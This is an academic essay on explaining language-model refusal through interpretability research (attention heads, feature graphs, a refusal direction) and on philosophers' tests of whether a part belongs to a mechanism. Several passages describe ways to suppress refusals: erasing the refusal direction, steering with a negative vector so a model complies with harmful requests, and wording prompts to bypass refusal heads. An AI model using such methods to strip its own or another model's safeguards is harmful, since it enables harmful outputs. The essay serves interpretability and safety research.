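# What Counts as Explaining a Model's Behaviour Across Levels of Organisation

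## What explaining a model's behaviour involves

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until the continuations are good, so nobody writes the model's rules. The people who ran the training cannot tell from those numbers why the model gives one answer and not another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking inside trained networks and experimenting on them. Some of their explanations name individual components, while others diagram learned concepts or describe the joint activity of a whole layer. Researchers disagree about how these explanations fit together and which would give good reason to trust a model.

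Refusal is a useful behaviour to start from, because researchers have explained it in all of these ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia. The task is to explain why it declines to write one for cleaning with both, which give off a toxic gas when mixed.

One way to explain a model's behaviour is to name a few components involved in it. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced refusals in three small open models to attention heads, which move information from one word to another. In each model, a head in a middle layer starts the process and later heads strengthen the signal. Frank calls these the gate and the amplifiers.

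Another kind of explanation is a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku using about 30 million learned features, each of which tends to respond to something a person can recognise. They then drew arrows to show the influence of one feature on another. For example, features for particular dangers activate features for harmful requests in general, which lead the model to refuse.

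The last kind of explanation does not refer to individual parts of the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) treats the activity of a whole layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each of 13 open chat models, it identifies one direction in that space on which refusal depends. Erasing that direction largely stops the model from refusing.

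These accounts could be rivals, or parts of one explanation, or answers to different questions. Deciding between those options takes some vocabulary.

### Looking inside a network, and changing it

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation is any value the network computes along the way for a particular input, as opposed to the weights, which training has fixed. Each layer's additions come from attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information between token positions. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", heads of one well-studied type match the second "cat" to the first and raise the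 probability of "sat". MLPs use neurons to process each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Interpreting a model neuron by neuron rarely works, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers instead have four main techniques. One only reads activations, and the other three change them.

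Researchers read a model's activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover some property, such as whether a prompt is politically sensitive. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In Frank's work, probes detected political sensitivity with 94 to 99% accuracy in four models, yet the models behaved very differently. On a set of Chinese-language outputs, one produced propaganda 94% of the time and another gave accurate answers 88% of the time. High probe accuracy can also mislead. Frank found that probes trained on randomly shuffled labels could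 reach 100% accuracy, and fell to chance only on a political category held out of their training.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and seeing how the behaviour changes. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion and has the same weaknesses. The same neurons often help represent many things, so damage in one place has effects all over the network. Removing an important component also may not change the behaviour if other components can do the same job.

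Activation patching is more delicate and takes three runs. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The second run uses "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". The third run repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carried information that affects the answer.

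*Refusal mechanisms* (2023), an early study by Andy Arditi and collaborators, examines refusal in the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers used requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", 16 for harmful objects and 16 for harmless ones. They took the activations of six attention heads, at one token position, from a harmful request and patched them into a request for a pie recipe. The model offered to help but warned against pies with illegal ingredients. When the researchers doubled the six heads' contribution, the model refused outright to explain how to make a pie. But on harmful requests, the model still refused when they ablated the six heads or gave them their activations from a harmless request. These heads are therefore enough to cause a refusal, but the model can refuse without them.

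Steering changes a layer's activation h to h + αs, where s is a vector and the number α sets the strength and sign of the change. A common choice for s is the layer's average activation over a set of harmful requests minus its average over harmless ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used 128 requests of each type. With a positive α the model refuses harmless requests, and with a negative α it complies with harmful ones.

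### Phenomena and mechanisms

The phenomenon is the behaviour being explained, and it should be stated as a relation between a range of inputs and a range of outputs. "The model refuses" is too loose, and studies of refusal have used more specific outputs. Lindsey and colleagues explained why the first token of a reply is "I", since Claude's refusals tend to begin "I apologize". *Refusal mechanisms* measured the difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure". Frank's main measure was the probability the model gives to the reply that belongs to a matched harmless prompt.

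A component can affect a model's output probabilities without changing whether the model refuses. In Phi-4-mini, one of Frank's three models, the gate head has a clear effect on the probability measure. But in a small test of generated text, the model refused all 30 prompts both before and after Frank ablated the gate. It took an intervention on 26 heads to reduce the count to 18. The gate may well be part of the explanation of a shift in probabilities, but on this evidence it is a badly incomplete explanation of why the model refuses.

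Explaining a behaviour also requires deciding what counts as the same behaviour. A model may decline because a request is dangerous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two in six models, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. The directions for the two types of refusal overlapped substantially, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean identical). Yet a probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. Whether researchers treat refusal as one behaviour or two therefore affects whether they find a single mechanism with some unexplained differences or two mechanisms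 that share a large part.

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. A heap of sand weighs the same however its grains are arranged, but a clock keeps time only if its parts are in the right places and work in the right order. Frank's account describes this kind of organisation, since the gate comes before the amplifiers and most of the later heads tested contribute less when Frank knocks out the gate.

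Predicting a model's behaviour achieves less than explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm without helping to cause it, and a probe can predict a refusal in the same way. A true description can also fail to explain. A language model produces every output by multiplying matrices and predicting the next token, so describing this process doesn't explain any particular output. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of treating such a description as an explanation the Re-description Fallacy. They add that even a complete mathematical description of the network, as one giant function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a given context.

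The single direction is a better explanation than this, because erasing it changes what the model does. But it doesn't explain how the network computes the direction from the words of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes roughly this criticism, that a direction is a high-level characterisation that gives limited insight into how refusal works.

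### Rivals, parts, or different questions

Some recent work combines explanations based on directions with explanations based on components. Cheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to three models and tested which connections in the later layers pass on its effect. Between 8 and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, while the remaining connections alone recovered almost none. Freezing where every head attends reduced steering performance by only 8.83%, so the vector works mostly through what the heads pass on rather than where they attend. In this combined explanation, the direction is a state of the layer, and the components carry that state forward to the output.

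*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 50 out of 32,768. Only one of the features that make up the direction carries the causal effect, and it promotes the opening word "As", a narrower role than the name "refusal direction" suggests. The dictionary came from the base model, before chat training, so the breakdown may not fit the chat model exactly.

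*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the roles differently, using directions to show how one can control refusal and features to show which components different categories of refusal share. The two accounts also differ in scope, because a feature graph describes the model's computation on one prompt, while a direction is an average over many.

The single-direction and feature-graph accounts of refusal do compete over whether there is more to refusal than one direction. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features most influential in refusals fall into several loose groups, which they took to suggest something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. This counts against the claim that refusal is nothing more than a single direction. But the single-direction experiments support only the weaker claim that erasing one direction is enough to stop most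 refusals, which is compatible with this finding. The accounts also come from different models, so agreement between a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku and a direction in Llama is suggestive at best.

### Two meanings of "level"

Saying that these accounts describe the model at different levels is ambiguous, because "level" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

A level of organisation is a position in a hierarchy of wholes and their working parts. An explanation of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, but firing has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as mechanisms nested within mechanisms. In a language model, the hierarchy runs from the whole network through groups of attention heads to a single head and the operations inside it.

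The vision scientist David Marr introduced levels of analysis in 1982, when he distinguished three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes, what algorithm it uses, and what physical form it takes. All three questions are about the same thing, and no answer is part of another. We can ask them about the whole network or about a single head. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of a "considerable danger of equivocation" here, because philosophers' arguments about explanation between levels of mechanisms do not carry over to other senses of "level".

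Frank's three models show the damage the confusion can do. The gate is head 17 of layer 17 in Qwen3-8B, head 7 of layer 13 in Phi-4-mini, and head 2 of layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B. Do the three models refuse in the same way? As an answer to Marr's question about the algorithm, yes, since a gate triggers amplifiers in each. As an answer to the question about form, no, because different heads do the work. (Strictly, the physical form is a set of chips, which interpretability researchers ignore, and the choice of heads is the nearest thing to it.)

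"A gate triggers amplifiers" and the list of heads are two descriptions of the same set of experiments. They fit together perfectly, but this isn't support from two levels of organisation, even if the first looks like a higher-level whole and the second like its lower-level parts. Going down a level would mean taking a head apart, as Cheng and colleagues did when they separated where heads attend from what they pass on. Going up would mean looking at what the whole model does. When this was tested in Phi-4-mini, ablating the gate changed nothing.

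### Where the positions part

The main question is what each kind of account must show to explain a behaviour, and when accounts at different levels of organisation support one another. Disagreements about this tend to concern one of four things.

The most basic question is what makes a part relevant to a mechanism, a relation philosophers call constitutive relevance. The gate in Qwen3-8B ranks 292nd among 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, so a researcher using that measure would discard it. Yet knocking it out weakens five of the six later heads that Frank tested. The six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat pose the opposite problem, because they can produce a refusal that the model can also produce without them. Whether such heads belong to the mechanism depends on the criterion for relevance, which ablation and patching do not supply.

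Researchers also disagree about whether one level is privileged. Features tend to split, so the same method finds fewer, coarser features or more, finer ones depending on the settings an experimenter chooses. Many researchers treat this as a defect to fix, and much of the field talks as if a network had one true set of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition, and would judge each one by how well it serves understanding, prediction and control for a given purpose. That view is harder to hold about a particular safety decision than about explanation in general, because the decision requires someone to pick a decomposition and rely on it.

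People also disagree about what interventions show. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors from three different training methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through nearly the same connections, with an overlap of around 90% or more. Steering successfully with one of them therefore does not show that it is the direction the model itself uses. An intervention can also push a network into a state it would never reach on its own. In their experiments on questions the model could not answer, Lindsey and colleagues often had to raise features far above their natural activity to get an interesting effect, and they concluded that they had captured only part of what was happening.

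The remaining dispute, and the one with the highest stakes, is over what a safety claim needs. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, because no one can test every input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests gave no sign of this error, but it became easy to explain and predict once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

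Many safety claims are about the absence of a mechanism, for instance that a model has no hidden goal. Showing this takes more evidence than showing that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Such a graph can be right about every step it includes and still be weak evidence that a hidden goal is absent, because the mechanism for that goal could be in the part of the model the graph leaves out.

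## How to test whether a part belongs to a mechanism

The six attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat can produce a refusal, but the model also refuses without them. To decide whether they belong to the mechanism for refusal, a researcher needs a rule for combining these mixed results. Neuroscientists have the same problem with neurons, and philosophers of science have argued for almost twenty years about what the rule should be.

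The argument goes back to *Explaining the Brain* (2007), in which the philosopher Carl Craver tried to distinguish good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones. He held that a good explanation describes "all and only" the components, activities and forms of organisation relevant to the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, treat meeting this standard as the main purpose of Craver's theory. An explanation can fall short of this standard by omitting something relevant or including something irrelevant. For example, an explanation of how a car drives should not mention the fuzzy dice inside it. Blood flow in the brain is a less obvious case. It rises when a person performs a mental task, and MRI scanners detect the rise. But preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing the task, so on Craver's view blood flow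 is not part of the mechanism.

Whether a component is relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich even hold that there are mechanisms only for things a worm does, not for the worm itself. A component can therefore be relevant to one phenomenon but not to a closely related one. For example, Frank's gate head in Phi-4-mini seems to be relevant to the probability of a reply but not to refusal.

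### Mutual manipulability

Craver and colleagues' main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and their connections, and they understand this reaction from start to finish. The sensory neurons ALML and ALMR turn the pressure into an electrical signal. Other neurons pass the signal to motor neurons, which make the muscles drive the worm backwards. Many other parts of the worm contribute nothing to this reaction.

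Craver's 2007 test for telling the two apart is mutual manipulability. Call the whole S and what it does ψ-ing, and call the part X and what it does φ-ing. (The Greek letters are psi and phi.) X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
3. some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

First, ALML is part of the worm. Second, removing it stops the worm from reversing. Third, making the worm reverse by tapping its head makes ALML fire. The second condition excludes things like blood flow. The third excludes parts that can disturb a behaviour without taking part in it. For example, a neuron that stayed silent whenever the worm reversed, but sent the muscles into spasm if an experimenter stimulated it strongly enough, would meet the second condition but fail the third.

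Craver also held that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of change is possible. But a part might meet one of the two conditions for relevance and fail the other. Craver and colleagues leave the verdict on such a part open, so on their view mutual manipulability is sufficient for relevance but not necessary. Several critics have read it as both. Their reading is partly understandable because, as Baumgartner and Casini point out, Craver himself ruled out blood flow on the ground that it fails the second condition alone.

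### Ideal interventions

"Change" has a technical sense in these conditions, which Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. On Woodward's theory, X causes Y if an ideal intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to be surgical, which means that it affects Y only by way of X. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), set out Woodward's four requirements for an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

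1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch that overrides X's other causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route other than X.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether firing in ALML makes the worm reverse, and tries to excite the neuron by warming the whole dish. The warmth may act on the muscles directly, which would violate the third requirement. Delivering current to ALML alone is better. But if the experimenter does this only when someone jolts the dish, the fourth requirement fails, because the jolts might be making the worm reverse.

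### The impossibility objection

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no part can meet Craver's third condition, because an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its parts is impossible. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium, which lowers the pressure inside them, and their tissue collapses. The leaf movement is the behaviour of the whole, and the three events in the cells are the activities of its parts.

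The argument starts from the premise that the movement cannot change unless something in the cells changes too. Philosophers say that the movement supervenes on the events in the cells. Now suppose that some intervention I changes the movement. It must also change at least one of the events in the cells, and by Woodward's theory this makes it a cause of that event as well. There are three ways this could happen:

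- I changes the movement, and the movement changes the cells.
- I changes the cells, and the cells change the movement.
- I changes the movement and the cells by separate paths.

In the first two cases a whole and its part stand in a causal relation, which most mechanists rule out because causes have to be distinct from their effects. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's point that speaking a whole sentence does not cause you to speak its first half. That leaves the third case, in which I affects the cells by a path that bypasses the movement. This breaks the third of Woodward's requirements, so I was not an ideal intervention on the movement with respect to the cells. The argument does not depend on the choice of I or on the plant, so it applies to every mechanism.

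Touching the leaf is a "fat-handed" intervention, which means it affects its target along two or more paths. The objection does not apply to experiments that intervene on a part and observe what happens to the whole, because the cells can change without the movement changing.

Nothing can pass the mutual manipulability test, and how much this damages Craver's account depends on how one reads him. If passing the test is necessary for relevance, then no part is ever relevant to any whole, and there are no mechanistic explanations of the kind he wanted to defend. If passing is only sufficient, parts may still be relevant, but the test can never show that they are.

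Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, identifies three claims that seem incompatible: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's mutual manipulability, and the claim that causation between levels is incoherent. If an ideal intervention on the whole changes the part, then on Woodward's theory the whole causes the part, which contradicts the third claim. Romero thinks the conflict is only apparent, and uses fat-handed interventions to explain relations between levels without positing causation between them.

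Another solution, which the philosopher Bert Leuridan adopts, is to accept that wholes and parts cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that every mechanism would then contain loops in which the whole and its parts affect each other instantaneously. They prefer to relax Woodward's requirements so that an intervention on a whole may also affect its parts directly, and to add a condition about timing so that the relation between whole and parts doesn't count as causation.

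This makes mutual manipulability consistent, but it weakens the evidence. If a touch affects the movement and the cells by separate paths, the touch alone can explain why the two change together. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore tell researchers to keep looking for a cause that changes the movement without affecting the cells. If every cause they find affects both, the best explanation is that events in the cells make up the movement. But the search can never be completed, because an untested cause might still change the movement without affecting the cells.

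### Three experiments on one process

Craver and colleagues concede that no one can intervene ideally on a whole with respect to its parts, but they deny that experimenters ever did so. Someone who taps a worm's head to make it reverse is supplying the input to the reversal, not adjusting the reversal as a whole.

Their 2021 reply therefore redescribes the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, ψ-in (the tap), and ends with an output, ψ-out (the backward movement). The activities of the parts come in between:

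intervention → ψ-in → … → X's φ-ing → … → ψ-out

Each arrow is ordinary causation between distinct events, so Woodward's requirements pose no special difficulty. There are still two levels, because the whole process is at a higher level than the steps that make it up. The reply builds on *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, where Harinen (2014) argued that an important class of relations between levels is causal.

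Three experiments then replace Craver's second and third conditions. Applied to ALML, they are:

- **Inhibit the part.** Silence ALML, tap the head, and see whether the worm still reverses. If it doesn't, or reverses differently, the tap needs ALML to have its normal effect.
- **Stimulate the part.** Leave the head alone and deliver current to ALML. If the worm reverses, activity in ALML can cause the output.
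- **Set the process going and record the part.** Tap the head and measure ALML while the worm reverses. If it fires, the tap drives ALML on occasions when the output follows.

In the recording experiment, the experimenter controls the input, so the result shows that the input causes the part's activity. It doesn't show that the activity contributes anything to the output, which is why the other two experiments are necessary. People often dismiss the recording experiment as merely correlational, which Craver and colleagues call a half-truth.

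If all three experiments succeed, X's φ-ing appears to lie causally between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues hold that a part's relevance consists in this causal position, and that the experiments are only evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats the older picture of a whole and its parts as interchangeable with the newer picture of a process. Baumgartner and Casini, who defend a rival theory called No De-Coupling, object that the newer picture turns belonging to a mechanism into a form of ordinary causation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, also concludes that the newer picture reduces membership in a mechanism to causal mediation, but does not think this undermines mechanistic explanation.

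### The matching condition

All three experiments can succeed and still mislead if they don't all involve the same activity. Suppose touching a worm's head makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts. An experimenter then makes the same neuron fire steadily at 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. The experimenter could truthfully report that the neuron "activates" in both experiments, but together they show only that touch causes bursts and that steady firing causes turning, not that the bursts cause turning.

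Activity of the same kind can also differ too much in amount. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and forcing ALML to fire much faster still is toxic and can kill it. It would be a mistake to put these together and conclude that firing is a step on the way from brushing to cell death, because no one can kill the neuron by brushing the worm. The firing rates that brushing causes are not the rates that kill. (The recording experiment should catch this case anyway, since it calls for occasions when the output occurs, and brushing never produces cell death. The bursts are the better argument for a separate condition.)

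Craver and colleagues therefore add a matching condition. Experimenters must inhibit or stimulate the same kind of activity that they record when the process runs normally, and the ranges of the two must overlap. The three experiments and this condition make up the test of matched interlevel experiments.

They admit that the condition is vague. They have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, or of how much overlap is enough. This matters little for firing rates, which an experimenter can compare numerically, but it matters more for patterns of activity, where someone has to decide which differences count.

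### Parts that fail the test and still belong

Passing the test is enough to show that a part is relevant, but a part that fails may still be relevant. Craver and colleagues give two examples to explain why.

An inhibition experiment can miss a part that belongs to a mechanism if another part can take over its work. Both kidneys normally regulate the concentration of the blood, but either can do it alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over, and the concentration doesn't change unless something puts the remaining kidney under strain. It would be wrong to conclude that the missing kidney had been doing nothing.

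The second case is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the part that holds the spindle between the two pedal arms. The spindle passes the test because turning it moves the bicycle. The bracket passes the inhibition experiment, because pedalling doesn't move the bicycle without it. But it fails the stimulation experiment, because no adjustment to it will drive the bicycle along a flat road, and the recording experiment, because pedalling doesn't change it. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism depends on stable structures like this, which do their job by staying the same.

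The test therefore secures only half of Craver's original standard, that an explanation should include "all and only" the relevant parts. An explanation limited to parts that have passed will meet the "only" half, but it may leave out parts that belong and yet fail the test, such as kidneys and brackets. For the same reason, failing the test doesn't justify removing a part from an explanation. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as the order in which things happen or the lack of a connection between two neurons. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, thinks that scientists often rely on background knowledge and inference to the best explanation instead, much as most people know that pistons help to drive a car and fuzzy dice don't.

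### The same experiments in a network

In a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is the researcher's chosen measure of the reply. A network fits the description of a process well because activity passes through its layers in a fixed order. The architecture alone therefore rules out some components as intermediate steps.

Researchers can inhibit a component by ablating it, then test whether the model still refuses a harmful request. They can stimulate a component by steering, which means pushing its activity towards what it would be on a harmful request, and test whether the model then refuses a harmless one. Activation patching from a harmful request is another way to stimulate it. To record a component's activity, they run matched harmful and harmless requests, using cases where the model refuses the harmful one, and compare the component's activations.

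Recording activations in a network is easy, but finding that a component responds to the input is only weak evidence that it belongs to the mechanism. Changing a few words of a prompt changes almost every activation that depends on them, at least slightly, so nearly every component will respond. The test therefore depends mostly on ablation, steering and the matching condition.

Matching is easier to check in a model than in a worm, because a researcher can read every activation exactly. A patched activation comes from a real run, so it is a value the component does take. Steering needs more care. If the steering vector is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, adding it once moves the harmless average exactly onto the harmful one. Adding it several times may push the layer beyond anything a real prompt produces, which is like forcing ALML to fire at toxic rates. A vector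 in another direction might also cause refusals, but through a different kind of activity than harmful requests produce. That would repeat the mistake with the 80-spike train.

The six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat show how much the matching condition can matter. Patching their activity between harmful and harmless requests had an effect, so the activity must differ between the two. But patching in the natural values produced only a warning. Getting an outright refusal required doubling the heads' contribution, and the doubled values may not occur on real prompts. The heads also fail the inhibition experiment, because the model can refuse without them. So the test does not establish that they belong to the mechanism for refusal.

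If ablating attention heads leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the heads may still belong to the mechanism, because networks can compensate for missing components, much as one kidney can compensate for the loss of the other. A researcher who suspects this can ablate the likely backups at the same time.

A network can also contain parts that a behaviour may depend on but that never vary. Many networks have biases, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds to its result whatever the prompt. A bias is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so recording it doesn't show whether the model needs it to refuse. The result of ablating a bias depends on what replaces it. Setting it to zero may stop the refusals, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because the average is the value it already has.

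## Whether belonging to a mechanism is more than causal mediation

Whether something as constant as a bias can belong to the mechanism for refusal depends on what it means to belong to a mechanism, and philosophers disagree about that. Craver, Glennan and Povich think a part belongs by lying causally between the input and the output. Şerban thinks that, on this view, constitution adds nothing to causation. Baumgartner and Casini think constitution is a separate, non-causal relation.

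### Relevance as causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues treat the matched experiments only as evidence that a part is relevant. In their view, the part's position between input and output makes it relevant. They call this "a kind of causal mediation", borrowing the term for an effect that runs partly or wholly through an intermediate variable.

In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed, roughly, that B lies between A and C if B makes C more probable than A does (P(C|B) > P(C|A)) and, once we know that B happened, learning about A doesn't change the probability of C (P(C|A and B) = P(C|B)). Wesley Salmon objected that a step on the way to an outcome can make it less likely. For example, a shot at goal may go in off the referee's head, even though hitting the referee lowers the chance of a goal. Craver and colleagues therefore follow Salmon in requiring a continuous process that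 links cause to effect, while admitting that philosophers have not settled what such a process is.

This account's main strength is that it makes levels easy to understand. The rising phase of a neuron's electrical pulse causes the later fall, but it can't cause the whole pulse, because it is one step within the pulse and would then cause itself. The account also explains why the experiments fail to detect a spare kidney, which lies between input and output even when removing it changes nothing.

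Craver and colleagues define betweenness for particular events, such as one tap and one pulse, and leave kinds of events for later work. Interpretability researchers need a definition for kinds of events, because a phenomenon in a language model covers a range of prompts.

### Nothing left over

Şerban argues that Craver and colleagues made their account coherent by giving up its distinctive feature, the relation of part to whole. She examines classic experiments on the action potential and finds that those meeting the requirements of the matched test establish mediation and need not be interpreted as showing constitution. If constitution is just causal betweenness, appealing to levels or to a special explanatory value doesn't make it a separate relation. She thinks mechanists can accept this cheerfully, because the power of their explanations always came from careful work on complicated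 causal structures.

Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, made a similar argument about earlier versions of the view, which helps show why so little is lost. If X causes Y through M, then studying M tells us under what conditions X will still cause Y. Suppose harmful requests produce refusals only through certain heads. A researcher can then predict that the model will answer a harmful request worded so that it doesn't affect those heads. The prediction is just as good whether or not anyone calls the heads components.

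Craver and colleagues can reply that the part-whole relation still holds, since each step is part of the process. This is true, but once a researcher knows that a head lies on the route from request to refusal, they need no further experiment to learn that its activity is a step on that route. Kistler (2025) tries to keep both relations in one model. He first uses experiments to build a purely causal model for each candidate part, then merges these models and adds constitution relations, using information about each variable and constraints of space and time. That seems a reasonable way to represent both relations, but the second step relies heavily on background knowledge.

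Baumgartner and Casini agree that the 2021 account reduces constitution to causation, and count this as a failure. Tapping a worm's head changes the input to its reversal but not the relation between taps and reversals, which is the phenomenon on this account. Changing that relation would take something like rewiring the worm. Similarly, a model's tendency to refuse stays the same under a new prompt, though further training can alter it. An experimenter who only varies the input therefore never manipulates the phenomenon, and the account loses the two-way dependence between whole and part that Craver started from in 2007.

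### What "between" could mean

Baumgartner and Casini also find three possible meanings of "causally between" in the 2021 account, and a fault in each.

On the path reading, a part is between input and output if some change in the input changes the part and some change in the part changes the output. The matched test establishes this, but recording the part and then either inhibiting or stimulating it would be enough, so the matching condition would have no purpose. The reading is also very permissive. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and in Baumgartner and Casini's example hair grows once testosterone falls below some threshold. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, the path reading still places testosterone between the drug and hair growth, even though the drug never affects hair growth along that path.

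The process reading rules this out. It requires that, under some set of background conditions, the same value of the part is both an effect of the input and a cause of the output. Baumgartner and Casini call this an active causal route. This reading is probably the most charitable, because it gives the matching condition a purpose and fits Craver and colleagues' talk of production. But a part can pass the matched test without lying on any active route.

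On the modulation reading, a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies on the causal path or affects how the path works, as oxygen affects whether a match starts a forest fire. This includes parts like the bicycle's bottom bracket. But the match doesn't cause the oxygen, and pedalling doesn't cause the bracket to hold the spindle, so neither the oxygen nor the bracket is causally between anything. Craver and colleagues could drop "between" and include such standing conditions, but then gravity and moderate temperatures would belong to almost every mechanism. They could instead include only conditions inside the object that acts, in this case the bicycle. However, they gave up on requiring such an object because some mechanisms, such as the scattering of light that makes the sky blue, don't have one.

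This dilemma is less serious for a language model, which has a clear boundary that easily includes the biases and excludes the data centre's cooling system. But the boundary also includes every fixed weight that the computation uses, and the same weights would belong to the mechanism for nearly everything the model does. It seems better to treat biases as background conditions and ask about betweenness only for activity that varies with the prompt.

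### A toy network that passes every test

Baumgartner and Casini support their objection to the process reading with a small set of equations. They translate easily into a toy network that sometimes refuses requests. It has two components, W and F, each either on or off, and it receives three types of prompt: chat, story and code. Any prompt may be harmful or harmless. The network follows three rules:

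- W is on if and only if the request is harmful.
- F is on if the prompt is a chat prompt, or if it is a code prompt and the request is harmful.
- The network refuses a chat prompt if W and F are both on, a story prompt if F is on, and a code prompt if W is on.

Left alone, it behaves like this:

| Prompt type | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | W off, F on: answers | W on, F on: refuses |
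| Story | W off, F off: answers | W on, F off: answers |
| Code | W off, F off: answers | W on, F on: refuses |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether F belongs to the mechanism by which harmful requests cause refusals. She inhibits F on a harmful chat prompt, and the network answers instead of refusing. She stimulates F on a story prompt, and the network refuses. Then she records F on code prompts and finds that it turns on when the request is harmful and the network refuses. F has only two values, so the values match across the experiments, and F passes every part of the test.

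Yet the harmfulness of a request never affects the reply through F. F is always on for chat prompts and always off for story prompts, so it can't transmit anything about the request in either case. On code prompts, F does vary with harmfulness, but the reply depends only on W.

In another experiment that exposes this, the researcher holds W at its current value and switches the request between harmless and harmful. If any influence ran through F, the reply would change for at least one type of prompt. The reply stays the same on chat and story prompts because F doesn't change, and it stays the same on code prompts even though F does. If she instead holds F fixed and lets W respond, the reply changes on code prompts, so W lies on an active route. Baumgartner and Casini take this test from Woodward. It requires the researcher to know the paths already, intervene surgically and keep the background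 conditions stable.

F passed because each experiment used a different type of prompt. With any single type, it would have succeeded in at most one experiment. On chat prompts, for example, stimulating F does nothing because it is already on, and recording it shows no difference between harmful and harmless requests. The experiments therefore have to use the same prompts. Craver's 2007 account required changes "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", a phrase the 2021 test omits. Restoring it wouldn't be enough, because someone who wants to explain refusal in general will consider all three types relevant.

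The matching condition needs the same repair. F is "off" on some prompts but never on a chat prompt, so switching it off on a chat prompt puts the network in a state that no chat prompt produces. Ablation to zero can cause the same problem in a real model. Activation patching avoids it if the two prompts differ only in whether the request is harmful. Copying F's value from a harmless chat prompt into a harmful one replaces "on" with "on", so nothing changes. Patching between matched prompts also gives the right answer for story and code prompts.

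This also improves the case for the six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. When researchers patched them during the pie request, any backup heads stayed in their harmless state, so the model's ability to refuse without these six doesn't matter here. For that pair of prompts, some influence of harmfulness runs through the heads. That influence was enough to produce a warning but not a refusal, so the case is better that they belong to a mechanism for caution than to the one for refusing outright.

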